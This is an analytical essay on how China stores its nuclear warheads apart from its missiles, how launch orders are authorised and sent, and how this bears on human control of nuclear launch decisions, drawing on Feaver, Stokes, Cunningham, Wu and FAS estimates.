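# China's central custody of nuclear warheads and human control of launch decisions

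## Nuclear control and the Chinese chain of authority

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for decades kept a small force, almost entirely of land-based missiles. That force is now growing quickly. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile was in the low 600s through 2024 and is on track to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. China does not publish its own count. The United States holds around 3,700 warheads and Russia around 4,300.

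In peacetime China keeps nearly all of its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, and only the top leaders of the Communist Party and the military can decide to use them. In November 2024 Xi Jinping, who leads both, joined US President Joe Biden in affirming that humans should control that decision. The custody system is much older than this statement and addresses a problem that every nuclear state has had to face, so the two do not necessarily reflect a shared distrust of letting machines make grave decisions.

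### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons faces two risks from its own arsenal. Someone may use a weapon without authority, whether by accident, in a panic or on purpose. Or the leaders may order a launch, perhaps after an attack has already landed, and the launch may fail because the order never arrives or the weapons are not ready. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist whose work supplies much of the vocabulary here, named this the always/never problem because the weapons must always work when the leadership wants them to and never otherwise.

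Negative control means the measures that prevent unauthorised use, such as locks, codes, guards, rules against handling a weapon alone, and storing warheads separately from missiles. Positive control means the measures that ensure the weapons can be used when the leadership orders it, such as backup communication links, crews on alert, reserve command posts and sometimes launch authority delegated in advance.

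Preventing unauthorised launches can conflict with ensuring that forces are able to retaliate. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) illustrates this with two approaches. Leaders can pre-delegate, authorising lower commanders in advance to launch under stated conditions. This speeds up the response but leaves fewer people between a commander and a launch. Leaders can instead approve every step themselves, but this slows the response and gives an enemy more reason to hope that a first strike on the capital would paralyse the whole force. A code that only the capital can supply prevents a rogue officer from launching, but it also prevents a loyal officer who has lost radio contact from doing so.

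Not every measure has this drawback. A sturdier communications network helps leaders both to order a launch and to forbid one. Coded locks on the warheads, which the Americans call permissive action links, let leaders hand a weapon to the troops while keeping the codes needed to arm it, so central control can last further into a crisis. But Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), judge that hardening a network against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all.

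The early American record contains both kinds of failure, which Bruno Tertrais recounts in his introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*. In 1960 a congressional committee learned that the protection of American nuclear weapons in Europe could depend on one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. This discovery led to the coded locks. In 1963, when Lyndon Johnson became president, the head of the White House Military Office found that nobody had updated the authenticator codes for six months. These codes prove that an order is genuine, so a real order from the president might have been rejected.

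### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver sorted states by how they handle this problem. Under assertive control, top leaders keep to themselves both the authority to use nuclear weapons and physical control over them. Under delegative control, military commanders hold usable weapons and some authority over them. A crew may be able to fire without having permission to do so. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), distinguishes the two systems by what happens when forces lose contact with the capital. An assertive system is built to fail safe, so the weapons stay where they are. A delegative system will "fail deadly", because whoever holds the weapons can still use them.

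Reliable data on the newer nuclear powers were so scarce that Feaver, in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992/93), proposed starting from the pressures on a state and deducing the system it would probably build. The method still suits China, about which outsiders know far less than they do about the United States.

His later chapter with Kenneth Geers describes the pressures most fully for the American case. Nuclear war could come fast and by surprise, and only specially trained people could fight it. So in 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions, which he partly wrote himself, that let the armed forces use nuclear weapons when there was no time to get a decision from him or his successor. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held this authority. The advantage was that an enemy could no longer disarm the country by killing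 the president.

Feaver and Geers argue that human nature weighs against pre-delegation. Pre-delegation only works if the commander already has everything he needs to issue a valid launch order, which means he can also make an invalid order look valid to everyone beneath him. Locks cannot guard against him, because a lock that could stop him would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. He would have been deciding for himself that a war had begun, and an elected leader might well have decided differently.

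A leadership will lean toward delegation if it mainly fears a surprise attack and toward assertive control if it mainly fears its own officers. Arceneaux likewise argues that assertive control typically grows out of political distrust of the military, and that it makes a force less certain to be able to answer a first strike.

Arceneaux and Narang both think the old two-way division is too static, and they are right. Military personnel have to fire the missiles, so every state must at some point give them the ability to do so, and the useful question is when. Narang thinks Pakistan would probably do this early in a crisis, since it relies on nuclear weapons to stop an Indian army that would otherwise overrun its own. Public evidence of China's peacetime practice and its published doctrine suggest that it would wait until very late, possibly until after a nuclear weapon had struck it, but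 nobody outside China has seen its system under that kind of strain.

Feaver called the Chinese system "relatively assertive" in his chapter for the Sokolski and Tertrais volume, and said that China had apparently put "never" ahead of "always" throughout. To explain why, he relied on a case study by Mark Stokes in the same book, which points to the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that Mao Zedong set off in 1966. Weapons engineers split into warring factions. In October 1966 the missile force flew a live nuclear warhead over populated areas in a test that some regarded as unauthorised. In 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Mao's chosen successor Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert, and Stokes argues that Mao took this for a bid to control the nuclear weapons. In his account, the memory of these events led the Party to centralise the warheads and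 to separate those who guard them from those who would fire them.

The story is plausible, but the evidence for the last episode is thin. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019), which draws largely on Chinese military textbooks and histories, finds very little reliable information about the nuclear units' role in the 1969 alert. It also dates central command of the missile force to regulations from 1967, two years before Lin's order. The Lin affair may have strengthened a preference for strict control, but it did not create it.

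### The Party and its army

The Chinese Communist Party commands the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, through its Central Military Commission (CMC). A handful of the Party's most senior politicians make up its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. Xi heads the Party and chairs the CMC. Cunningham concludes that leaders on both the Standing Committee and the CMC must authorise any alert or use of nuclear weapons. Tertrais, writing six years earlier, said only that some combination of top Party and military leaders would probably decide.

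Below them, the most important service is the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles and was called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015. The army, navy and air force receive their operational orders through regional headquarters called Theater Commands, but the CMC commands the Rocket Force directly. The Rocket Force also operates many missiles with conventional warheads, and the CMC can assign those units to a Theater Command for a joint campaign. Only the CMC commands the nuclear units, and it cannot assign them to a Theater Command. A separate organisation within the Rocket Force, now called Base 67, looks after the nuclear warheads.

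The submarines that carry nuclear missiles belong to the navy. Many expected a reform in 2015 and 2016 to move them under the Rocket Force, but Cunningham saw little evidence of such a move. She also could not establish the navy's role in handling the warheads.

All of this involves the principal-agent problem, the difficulty a leader has in making sure that subordinates do what he wants. Feaver brought the idea into the study of civil-military relations, with political leaders as the principal and officers as their agents, as Military Strategy Magazine notes. In the Chinese missile force, for example, the leadership has for years demanded that units train under realistic conditions. According to Chinese media reports that Cunningham cites, some units delayed exercises until their best people were available or the weather was ideal, to score well in the evaluation. Without openly disobeying,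 these units pursued high scores instead of the combat readiness their leaders wanted, and Beijing could have trouble telling the two apart.

Leaders who cannot see what goes on inside a missile brigade can still prevent an unauthorized nuclear launch by withholding warheads, whatever the brigade's officers think. Central custody does not ensure that the brigade can launch when ordered, however. A crew that has learned to pass inspections may still fail when the order comes, and custody of the warheads gives leaders no better view of the crew's competence.

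China's declared policy makes the delays caused by central custody easier to accept. Since 1964 it has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. A state that plans to fire first, or to use nuclear weapons to stop an invading army, needs them ready near the front, but a state that plans only to retaliate can respond slowly if enough of its force survives the first strike. Narang observes that states which have decided to absorb a nuclear strike before responding often choose highly assertive control. Cunningham finds the same logic in Chinese doctrine, which contains only one type of nuclear campaign, the counterstrike.

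China's no-first-use pledge remains a political promise that foreign governments cannot verify. Chinese strategists also disagree about whether the pledge would allow China to launch its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the enemy missiles land. Doing so would require a much faster force than China has traditionally had, and the Pentagon believes that China is now building toward that capability.

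### Automation, autonomy and the four steps of a launch

Machines can speed up nuclear command and control through automation or autonomy. Automation means a machine carries out steps that people fixed in advance, such as passing on an order. Autonomy means a machine chooses a target or an action without a person approving that choice.

The Chinese missile force has pursued automation for half a century. During a test launch in 1985, Cunningham reports, it tried out a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters, using it to relay a commander's spoken instructions to the people carrying them out. By the early 2000s an automated command system could send orders to missile units, combine intelligence from several sources and let a distant headquarters watch launch preparations by video. Chinese officers called this "command automation", a phrase readers may now associate with artificial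 intelligence, but nothing in Cunningham's account suggests that the network had any part in deciding whether to fire.

The line between human control and autonomy is less clear in practice. If software identifies an attack and recommends a reply, and an officer with two minutes to decide approves it, this is not autonomy by the definition above, because a person approved the choice. But he may have contributed very little to it.

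Feaver and Geers compare pre-delegation to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to make retaliation possible even if the leadership was dead. In both cases, leaders set the conditions for launch in advance. An officer with such instructions can still hesitate or suspect a false alarm, whereas a program that applied them by itself would do only what its designers had provided for.

It helps to divide a launch into four steps, because a machine can have a large role in one and none in the next.

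- **Warning.** Sensors, and the people who read them, establish whether an attack is coming or has already happened. China has radars for the former and began building a network to detect nuclear explosions in 1974.
- **Decision.** The leaders choose whether to use nuclear weapons, which ones and against what.
- **Transmission.** The order travels from the leaders to the launch units, which check that it is genuine.
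- **Execution.** Crews prepare the missiles and fire them. In China this has traditionally included bringing the warheads out of storage and mating them, that is, fitting them to the missiles.

A rule that humans must control the decision applies to the second step. It would allow a great deal of automation in the other three, although a warning system that left the leaders only a few minutes to decide would put heavy pressure on their decision. Locking up the warheads mainly affects the fourth step, and it restrains people as much as machines.

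The custody system is ambiguous evidence about Chinese attitudes to machines. Leaders who distrust their officers might want a human hand on every warhead, or they might come to prefer a machine that has no ambitions and cannot join a faction. Cunningham describes a habit among China's top leaders of keeping strict control over strategic weapons, including non-nuclear ones, which suggests that their concern about who commands extends beyond the nuclear arsenal. Strict custody and the 2024 statement may reflect a general reluctance in Beijing to let machines make military decisions, or only a refusal to let anyone or anything outside the top leadership make nuclear launch decisions.

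## Where China keeps its warheads and how they reach the missiles

Base 67 probably stores Chinese nuclear warheads for most of their service lives in a tunnel complex in the Qinling Mountains of Shaanxi province. Each of the six regional missile bases also has its own storage, but the number of warheads kept there is unknown. The number matters because storing warheads days away by rail restrains a missile brigade far more than storing them nearby.

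Two studies supply much of the public evidence. *China's Nuclear Warhead Storage and Handling System* (2010), by the American analyst Mark Stokes, gave an early and unusually detailed description. Stokes, a former US Air Force officer and defence attaché in Beijing, traces the leadership's caution to the Cultural Revolution. In *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis found its general story unsurprising and its detail "jaw-dropping". In March 2026 Matthew Bruzzese built on Stokes's work in *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, which the firm BluePath Labs prepared for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), the US Air Force's centre for research on the Chinese military.

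### One service, separate units

China set up its warhead custody unit in 1958, six years before its first nuclear test, and put it directly under the Central Military Commission (CMC). The unit moved to Shaanxi in 1969, the year of the border conflict with the Soviet Union and of Lin Biao's alert. It became part of the missile force in 1980. That force was founded in 1966, so for fourteen years the people who kept the warheads and the people who would fire them belonged to different organisations, both under the CMC.

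China's warheads and missiles have belonged to the same military organization since 1980. Soldiers keep the warheads, although the term "separate storage" can suggest that civilians hold them and hand them to soldiers in an emergency. The United States began with roughly that arrangement in the late 1940s, when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs. Stokes told Defense News that Western arms control specialists may have missed that China's custodians are soldiers because the Chinese officials they dealt with were civilians (Minnick 2010, *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd*).

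In normal times, a Rocket Force unit already has the warheads, and the leadership withholds their transfer to the units with the missiles. Even good sources still use wording that suggests the military does not have them. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the latest in a series of estimates from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that warheads "would be handed over to the military" in normal times.

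Base 67 and the missile brigades both answer to Rocket Force headquarters, which makes the separation between warheads and missiles weaker in one respect than it would be under a civilian custodian. A civilian custodian would belong to a different ministry, with its own chain of command and loyalties. If the Rocket Force's own leaders were the problem, the separation would offer less protection, and the CMC would have to rely on its direct command of the nuclear units.

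In the passage that Lewis quotes, Stokes adds that the missile force appeared to manage its warheads separately from China's civilian system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and that it also seemed to control warheads meant for the air force and navy. FAS now assigns about 90 warheads to submarines and bombers, so the Rocket Force may have custody of many weapons that other services would fire. However, Stokes wrote when the air force's nuclear mission was dormant, and the arrangement may have changed since.

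### From the depot to the brigade

Base 67 is one of the Rocket Force's nine numbered bases, which are large formations more like an army corps than a single site. Kristensen and colleagues list Bases 61 to 66 as the missile formations, each with six to eight brigades. Base 68 maintains infrastructure, and Base 69 probably handles training and missile tests.

At the depot, Base 67 both guards and tests warheads. Testing here means checking parts, since China signed the treaty banning nuclear explosions in 1996. Warheads need regular maintenance because they contain explosives, electronics and usually tritium, a radioactive gas that loses half its quantity in about twelve years. Some traffic in and out of the depot would therefore continue even if China never had another crisis. The Washington Times' *China nuclear arms* (2010), an article on Stokes's findings, describes temperature and humidity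 controls and computerised tracking of the warheads.

Trains and trucks carry warheads between the depot and the missile bases, and aircraft rarely do. Bruzzese, whose findings Kristensen and colleagues rely on here, identifies a separate "equipment inspection" unit in each base that stores, manages and transports the warheads assigned to the brigades in that area. Its name suggests that it also checks them. The unit works with the base's logistical support regiment to send warheads to the brigades, and the regiment may do the shipping by rail and road.

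The brigade has the launchers and the crews. Bruzzese judges that for most brigades, warheads are fitted to missiles at the base level, so a mobile missile crew may never have to handle a bare warhead. At the three new silo fields, the brigade's own people probably fit the warheads on site, likely because a missile in a silo cannot be driven to the technicians as a truck-mounted one can.

The Pentagon describes Chinese units in ordinary peacetime status as having "separated launchers, missiles, and warheads". Minnick mentions a depot for missile components in a different province from the warheads. According to The Washington Times, the military also stored missile fuel away from the warheads, which applies to older liquid-fuelled missiles. Newer missiles have solid fuel already inside them, so they do not need to be fuelled before launch.

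Warhead custody matters more for the DF-26, a truck-mounted missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, than for any other Chinese system, because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. FAS counts about 300 launchers and assigns them only about 100 nuclear warheads. Some analysts believe that crews can swap one kind of warhead for the other even after the missile is on its truck. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that it is so simple, because the nuclear mission needs its own hardware, software and trained people. At least one brigade reportedly has both missions. In such a brigade, a conventional missile becomes nuclear when a nuclear warhead arrives from the inspection unit and is fitted to it.

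It is unclear who is in charge of the regional warhead stores, and the FAS researchers give two versions. In their list of units, *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026), they say Base 67 is responsible for smaller storage sites in each base area. In their main text, they follow Bruzzese and say each missile base's own inspection unit is responsible.

These arrangements provide quite different safeguards. If Base 67 runs the regional stores, a missile base commander cannot get a warhead without the help of an outside organisation. If the inspection unit answers to him, he commands both some warheads and the missiles that could carry them, and only the boundary between two of his own units keeps them apart. Stokes described a peacetime system "separate and distinct" from the missile bases and their launch brigades, which fits the first arrangement. Bruzzese's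 account is probably the safer guide to the present, because it is sixteen years newer and China has reorganised the missile force in the meantime, but the published evidence is not strong enough to settle the point.

Outsiders also don't know how the warheads are divided between the central depot and the regions. According to an undated CASI toolkit for US commanders, most are stored long term at Base 67, with a "small number" forward at each missile base. The toolkit is some years old, since it lists one brigade of DF-41 missiles and FAS now identifies DF-41s at three bases. "Small number" is also vague. Ten warheads at each of six bases would be 60, about a tenth of the arsenal, while thirty at each would be 180, nearly a third. Kristensen and colleagues place most warheads at the regional stores and the central depot but don't estimate the split. They say it is unclear how many the bases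 and brigades hold, and that a few units might keep warheads installed on missiles or in nearby stores from which the CMC could release them quickly.

### How outsiders piece this together

China discloses little about how it stores its warheads, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Stokes located the depot using Google Earth images and Chinese-language publications from the military and other institutions. He was also helped by the five-digit numbers that Chinese units use in public in place of their real names. The old Base 22, for example, was Unit 96401. Once a researcher has matched a number to a unit, any later mention of the number may help show where the unit is or what it does.

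Chinese military media write about the troops who look after warheads, but use euphemisms such as "equipment inspection." An article can describe such a unit's training and discipline without mentioning nuclear weapons, so the reader has to know already what the equipment is. Researchers can learn a lot from these articles, but one who misinterprets a single phrase may mistake an ordinary maintenance unit for a warhead unit and then misread everything else published about it.

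Satellite images offer a partial check on where China keeps its warheads. Chinese bases increasingly follow standard layouts, so analysts who have identified one can recognise others. But a photograph of a tunnel entrance does not show what is inside. At two of the three new silo fields, Kristensen and colleagues have found underground works that they say could be warhead stores.

They also draw on conversations with officials and published government assessments, especially those from the United States. The US assessments are based on intelligence that private researchers don't have, but they seldom include evidence. Kristensen and colleagues warn that these assessments can reflect worst-case thinking, and that governments and private analysts cite each other until a guess looks like an established fact.

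That warning applies especially to custody. FAS cites Stokes and Bruzzese on storage, Bruzzese builds on Stokes, and CASI published both Bruzzese's study and the toolkit for commanders. Their agreement is still some evidence, because later researchers had new Chinese material and better images and could have found Stokes wrong, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent investigations would be.

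The supply of new material is also shrinking. Chinese censorship seemed to be loosening in 2010, which helps explain how a study like Stokes's was possible, but a more recent crackdown on open sources has reversed this. If China changes how it stores its warheads over the next few years, outsiders may keep repeating the old description for some time before they notice.

### What separate storage prevents

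Missile brigades cannot launch a nuclear attack without warheads, and neither can Base 67, which stores warheads but has no missiles. Plotters would need custodians willing to release a warhead, people to move it, technicians to fit it and a crew to fire it, and they would have to keep the plot secret throughout the journey. This barrier does not depend on locks inside the warhead, so outsiders can assess it even though they know little about Chinese technical use-controls.

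Central custody of warheads guards against mistakes as well as plots. If a brigade received a false launch order, whether forged or produced by a software fault, its crew could do a great deal of damage with a conventional missile but could not fire a nuclear one. This safeguard is the closest connection between warhead custody and the later promise of human control over launch decisions, and it is a by-product of a much older system.

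Stokes attributes the special treatment of warheads to their political significance and the possible consequences of "an accident, incident, or unauthorized use". The Washington Times reports his finding that rival communist groups tried to seize nuclear weapons in Qinghai and Xinjiang during the Cultural Revolution. The danger was real, but its size is unclear because the newspaper doesn't say how close they came. Such attempts help explain why a government might want few storage sites. FAS counts about 45 missile brigades, of which about 34 have nuclear-capable ballistic missiles or are getting them. Keeping warheads at each of those 34 would add that many places to guard, all among soldiers whose main job is something else.

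Central storage, however, means that a faction could gain most of the arsenal by taking control of one depot, rather than the handful of warheads it could take from a single brigade. It could not easily use the depot's warheads without the missiles, which are with other units, but it could deny them to everyone else. The leadership has in effect accepted dependence on one organisation to avoid many small risks in the brigades. That is reasonable if the CMC can watch one organisation more closely than dozens of brigades, but the secrecy around Base 67 prevents outsiders from checking whether it does.

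Keeping warheads in climate-controlled tunnels reduces the risk of accidents, because they are away from fuelled missiles that may catch fire and crews do not use them in launch drills. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described the Chinese view to Minnick, saying that China's so-called nuclear missiles "are not nuclear in peacetime". He contrasted them with American and Russian missiles on high alert, which he thought were in danger of accidental launch. Accidents can still happen in storage or on a train, but a missile with no nuclear warhead cannot cause the most dangerous kind, an accidental launch that starts a nuclear war.

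Central storage reassures foreign governments less than it might. An American commander who sees DF-26 launchers leaving their garrison cannot tell whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues worry that the United States could mistake conventional strike preparations for nuclear ones. The custodians would know that the nuclear warheads were still in storage, but an observer in Washington would have to trust that they were.

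### What it costs

Keeping most of the arsenal in one place makes that place a valuable target, so China protects the depot by keeping it deep under rock. Stokes thought it "may be one of the most secure warhead stockpile facilities in the world". Hans Kristensen, who leads the FAS work, told Minnick in 2010 that the missile bases compensated somewhat for the vulnerability of a central depot, though the bases were also limited in number. He thought Chinese planners had accepted this because they wanted a basic deterrent and were not preparing to fight a long nuclear war.

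The second drawback of storing warheads in the mountains is the risk of moving them to the missiles. Rail journeys can last days, and Stokes judged that warheads are most exposed to theft or accident in transit. The risk exists in peacetime too, because trains and trucks also move warheads back and forth then. It increases as the stockpile grows. As late as 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s. If China kept the same share of a force three times that size in the depot, it would have about three times as many warheads to move in a crisis.

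An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to cross the Pacific, so warheads that are days from their launchers cannot be used in a launch on warning, as CASI concludes in its toolkit. China's leaders would have to order the warheads out well before they needed them, based on a guess about what the enemy was going to do. Washington might see an early order as preparation for an attack, but if China's leaders waited too long, the warheads might still be on a train when the attack came.

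Kristensen and colleagues think China can retaliate without keeping its missiles on alert. A nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension and perhaps conventional war, which would give it time to fit the warheads to its missiles. China's launchers are also in tunnels across large mountain areas, and even a big nuclear power could not be sure of destroying them all.

The argument is good against the fear of a sudden nuclear strike in peacetime, but it is weaker if a conventional war comes first, which its own reasoning makes the most likely case. The warheads would then have to travel during the war, while an enemy with long-range bombers and missiles was attacking railways and bridges for ordinary military reasons. The slower the leadership is to release warheads, the greater the chance that it will have to move them under fire. Larger regional stores would reduce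 this problem by putting more warheads near their missiles before the fighting began, but they would lose some of the protection that distance provides. It would therefore be useful to know how many warheads those stores hold.

### How many warheads, and how many on missiles

FAS estimates that China had about 620 warheads as of July 2026. Its researchers estimated about 410 in March 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and Reynolds, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2023*) and about 500 in January 2024 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*). The estimate has grown by half in a little over three years.

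The latest total depends partly on the Pentagon's figure. The table behind it, in Kristensen and colleagues' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), assigns 409 warheads to intercontinental missiles, 100 to the DF-26, 72 to submarines and 20 to bombers, and adds 19 for launchers still on the way. Of the 409, 150 are for missiles in the new silos. Nobody outside government has seen these warheads. Kristensen and colleagues say they can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos, so they assign them. Without the silo warheads and the 19 extra ones, their count would be about 450.

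American predictions also have a mixed record. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the Chinese arsenal at 150 to 360 warheads and thought it could exceed 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's estimate for that year. Projecting an arsenal's future size is different from estimating its present size, and the evidence for rapid growth in new silos and missiles is strong. Still, 620 is best read as a figure that FAS considers plausible and has reconciled with a secret estimate. The FAS researchers are more confident in their numbers for China than in those for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea, but less confident than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

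FAS thinks 34 of China's warheads, or about one in eighteen, may have been on launchers as of January 2026. The figure is based partly on US intelligence reports that some land-based missiles reach a higher state of readiness during exercises, and partly on private remarks by US officials that submarines on patrol might be carrying nuclear-armed missiles. FAS says its assessment has "considerable uncertainty" and does not divide the 34 between land and sea. Since it allots 12 warheads to each submarine, a single armed submarine would account for about a third of the total, and the number could be much smaller if US officials are wrong about the submarines.

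The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, wrote that China was the only nuclear weapons state that kept all its warheads in storage. Under the counting rules of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian deployed warheads, China's total would have been zero. The step from zero to 34 seven years later looks like the beginning of a change in practice, but it could equally reflect new statements by American officials about something China had been doing for years, or had never done.

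Even if FAS is right about the 34 warheads, about 94 percent of the arsenal remains in storage. Those 34 would matter most for human control, because they could be launched without a train journey or the involvement of a second unit. A launch would depend only on the order, the crew that received it and whatever locks the warheads have.

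## How a Chinese launch order is authorised and sent

In 1967 the Central Military Commission (CMC) issued regulations that put the missile force's development, deployments, movements and operations under its direct control. Commands passed from the CMC to the force's headquarters, then to a missile base, then to a battalion. Cunningham traces the present system to this arrangement.

The missile force was in no condition to follow the new rules. China had created it in July 1966 by merging public security troops with the artillery's missile units, and rival cliques then fought over it. On 4 July 1967 the CMC appointed General Xiang Shouzhi as commander, but nobody told him. Forty-three days later he was politically denounced and lost the post, still unaware that he had held it. Wu (2013) takes this account from Xiang's memoir in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, a study of how much confidence China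 and its rivals have had in the Chinese arsenal.

American intelligence analysts thought in 1972 that China's procedures for commanding strategic weapons were "still in the formative stages". They admitted in *Peoples Republic of China* that they had learned very little about the missile force since first identifying it in 1967. Chinese sources support their judgement. Until after the Cultural Revolution, the force could not launch its missiles without technicians from the defence industry or the test bases, and Premier Zhou Enlai warned that it might become an "empty shell". Cunningham, citing Wu, writes that the force became able to launch nuclear weapons on its own in 1984. Beijing therefore kept control of the missiles for the first seventeen years of the regulations partly because the soldiers could not fire them unaided.

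The force also lacked a strategy on which to base its operating rules. In the 1980s Major General Li Lijing took charge of studies on how the missile force should conduct operations. He found almost at once that China had no formal nuclear strategy, and he reported this to his superiors. In 1987 some 50 to 60 experts met in Beijing to draft one. The CMC endorsed it two years later, some twenty years after the rule on who commanded the missiles was set. *Making China's nuclear war plan* (John Lewis and Xue Litai, 2012) gives this account, drawing on Chinese military histories.

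### Lin Biao's order of October 1969

China's only known nuclear alert took place in 1969, two years after the regulations. Chinese troops had attacked Soviet troops on the border early that year, and by August Moscow was making nuclear threats. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Mao left Beijing for Wuhan on 15 October, and Lin Biao, who ran the CMC's daily business, went to Suzhou. On 17 October Lin issued the "No. 1 Order", which put all the armed forces on alert. The order sent 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels away from their bases, according to the journalist Mark O'Neill in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*.

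Wu accepts that the order covered the missile force, as did Lewis and Xue in an earlier book that Cunningham cites. But Lewis and Xue argue that China's small arsenal deterred Moscow from a surgical attack, "and Mao knew it", while Wu thinks it was too weak to deter anyone.

The weapons China had in 1969 support Wu's account. It had two H-6 bombers ready for nuclear use and a small number of DF-2 and DF-2A missiles. The DF-2A had a range of about 1,250 kilometres. It used liquid oxygen, which could not be stored in the missile for long, so a crew had to fire within hours of fuelling it. Its bulky fuelling equipment also kept it close to fixed facilities. Cunningham reports that Wu said the DF-2 could not reach a Soviet city, but Wu acknowledges in his own article that it could threaten several cities in the Russian Far East. Only an H-6 on a one-way flight could, in theory, have reached Moscow.

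Wu also finds little sign that the Chinese or Soviet government took China's nuclear force seriously. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, said in 1964 that the DF-2 could at least "embolden ourselves". When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou at Beijing airport in September 1969, Zhou promised that China would resist a preventive war "to the end" but did not mention nuclear retaliation. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, recalled that the Soviets had not feared China's nuclear potential. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, wrote in his memoir that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told him in 1970 that a large strike on China would lead to world war and a limited one to endless guerrilla warfare. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, a paper that the British government published, relies on the same memoir.

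Zhou's silence is weaker evidence than Wu suggests. Lewis and Xue point out that China's leaders publicly rejected nuclear deterrence at the time and associated it with "imperialist blackmail", so Zhou might have avoided a nuclear threat even if he had believed in one. The Soviet recollections are more persuasive, although both men were recalling events years later. On balance, Wu has the better case, and the 1969 alert reveals little about how China would handle a nuclear force that could retaliate.

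Lin's order would reveal more about authority if historians could establish whether Mao had approved it. Cunningham finds very little reliable information about Lin's intentions. Lin had written private notes telling himself never to act before Mao did and always to follow him, but a chapter in a Chinese-language history from the Chinese University of Hong Kong Press, *难识庐山真面目* (roughly "Hard to know the true face of Mount Lu"), argues that once he became Mao's successor he could not hold himself back and wanted to test whether the position was real. On this reading, Lin issued the order on his own initiative. However, the argument is based on Lin's character and motives, not on a record of what passed between the two men.

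In the same year, the CCP Central Committee (1969) sent an order to the provinces and troops along the frontier with the words "Chairman Mao's comment: Act accordingly" above the text. Neither Wu nor Cunningham mentions any such endorsement of the No. 1 Order. Mao could have agreed by telephone or afterwards, so the lack of a written comment is not conclusive, but the published evidence leans towards Lin having acted first. Stokes's claim that Mao saw the alert as a bid for the nuclear weapons also makes more sense if the order surprised him.

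The 1967 regulations put the missile force under the CMC, which Lin ran from day to day, so his order came from the right institution. But they did not settle whether a deputy could use the CMC's authority while the chairman was in another city. They also gave Lin less control than Stokes's account may suggest, because the unit that kept the warheads did not yet belong to the missile force and had its own line to the CMC. Neither Cunningham nor Wu reports that the unit released any warheads.

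### Who has to agree

China's top leadership now decides separately whether to raise the missile force's alert level and whether to use nuclear weapons. The first decision may come days or weeks before the second. Even careful sources describe the top leadership differently.

Cunningham gives two versions of who decides in the same essay. She writes that leaders on the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must agree when she describes the chain of command, citing a 2015 book from the Chinese military's academic press. But she writes that the CMC and the Politburo give the order to release warheads. The Standing Committee has seven members and the full Politburo about two dozen, so these are different groups. She may be using "Politburo" as shorthand for the Standing Committee.

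A third possibility is that the chairman makes the decision in practice. Xi heads both the Party and the CMC, and China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the CMC's work. Either body seems unlikely to order a nuclear launch against his wishes, and almost as unlikely to refuse him. But this is an inference from his position. Cunningham found no public legal framework for nuclear command, and therefore no public rules on voting, a quorum or who takes over if the chairman dies. Recent purges have also left vacancies on the CMC, which make its share in any joint decision even harder to judge.

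These versions imply different kinds of human control. If a committee must agree, several people can question the intelligence or object to the target. If the chairman decides alone, as an American president can, the decision depends on one person's judgement. A committee takes longer to assemble, which matters little if China intends to respond only after an attack, but would matter a great deal if its leaders had to decide while missiles were in the air.

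The same people apparently decide on the use of every kind of Chinese nuclear weapon. Wu says that Chinese doctrine has no category of "theater nuclear forces", that all Chinese nuclear weapons count as strategic, and that they all need the same authorisation. He rejects the suggestion by some Western scholars that China has one strategy for its long-range missiles and a looser one for regional war. If he is right, a commander facing Taiwan could not use a nuclear-armed DF-26 on his own authority, just as he could not use an intercontinental missile.

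### Three levels of alert

The missile force has three levels of alert. At the first, the peacetime level, the warheads and missiles are kept separate. At the second, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third, they are ready to do so.

Warheads may leave the central depot for the missile units only after the leadership has ordered the force above the first level. Cunningham does not say whether they move at the second level or the third. The second seems more likely, because a unit without warheads cannot be ready to fire them. The leaders therefore probably give up their strongest physical safeguard when they raise the force from the first level to the second, and they may do so before anyone has decided to use a nuclear weapon.

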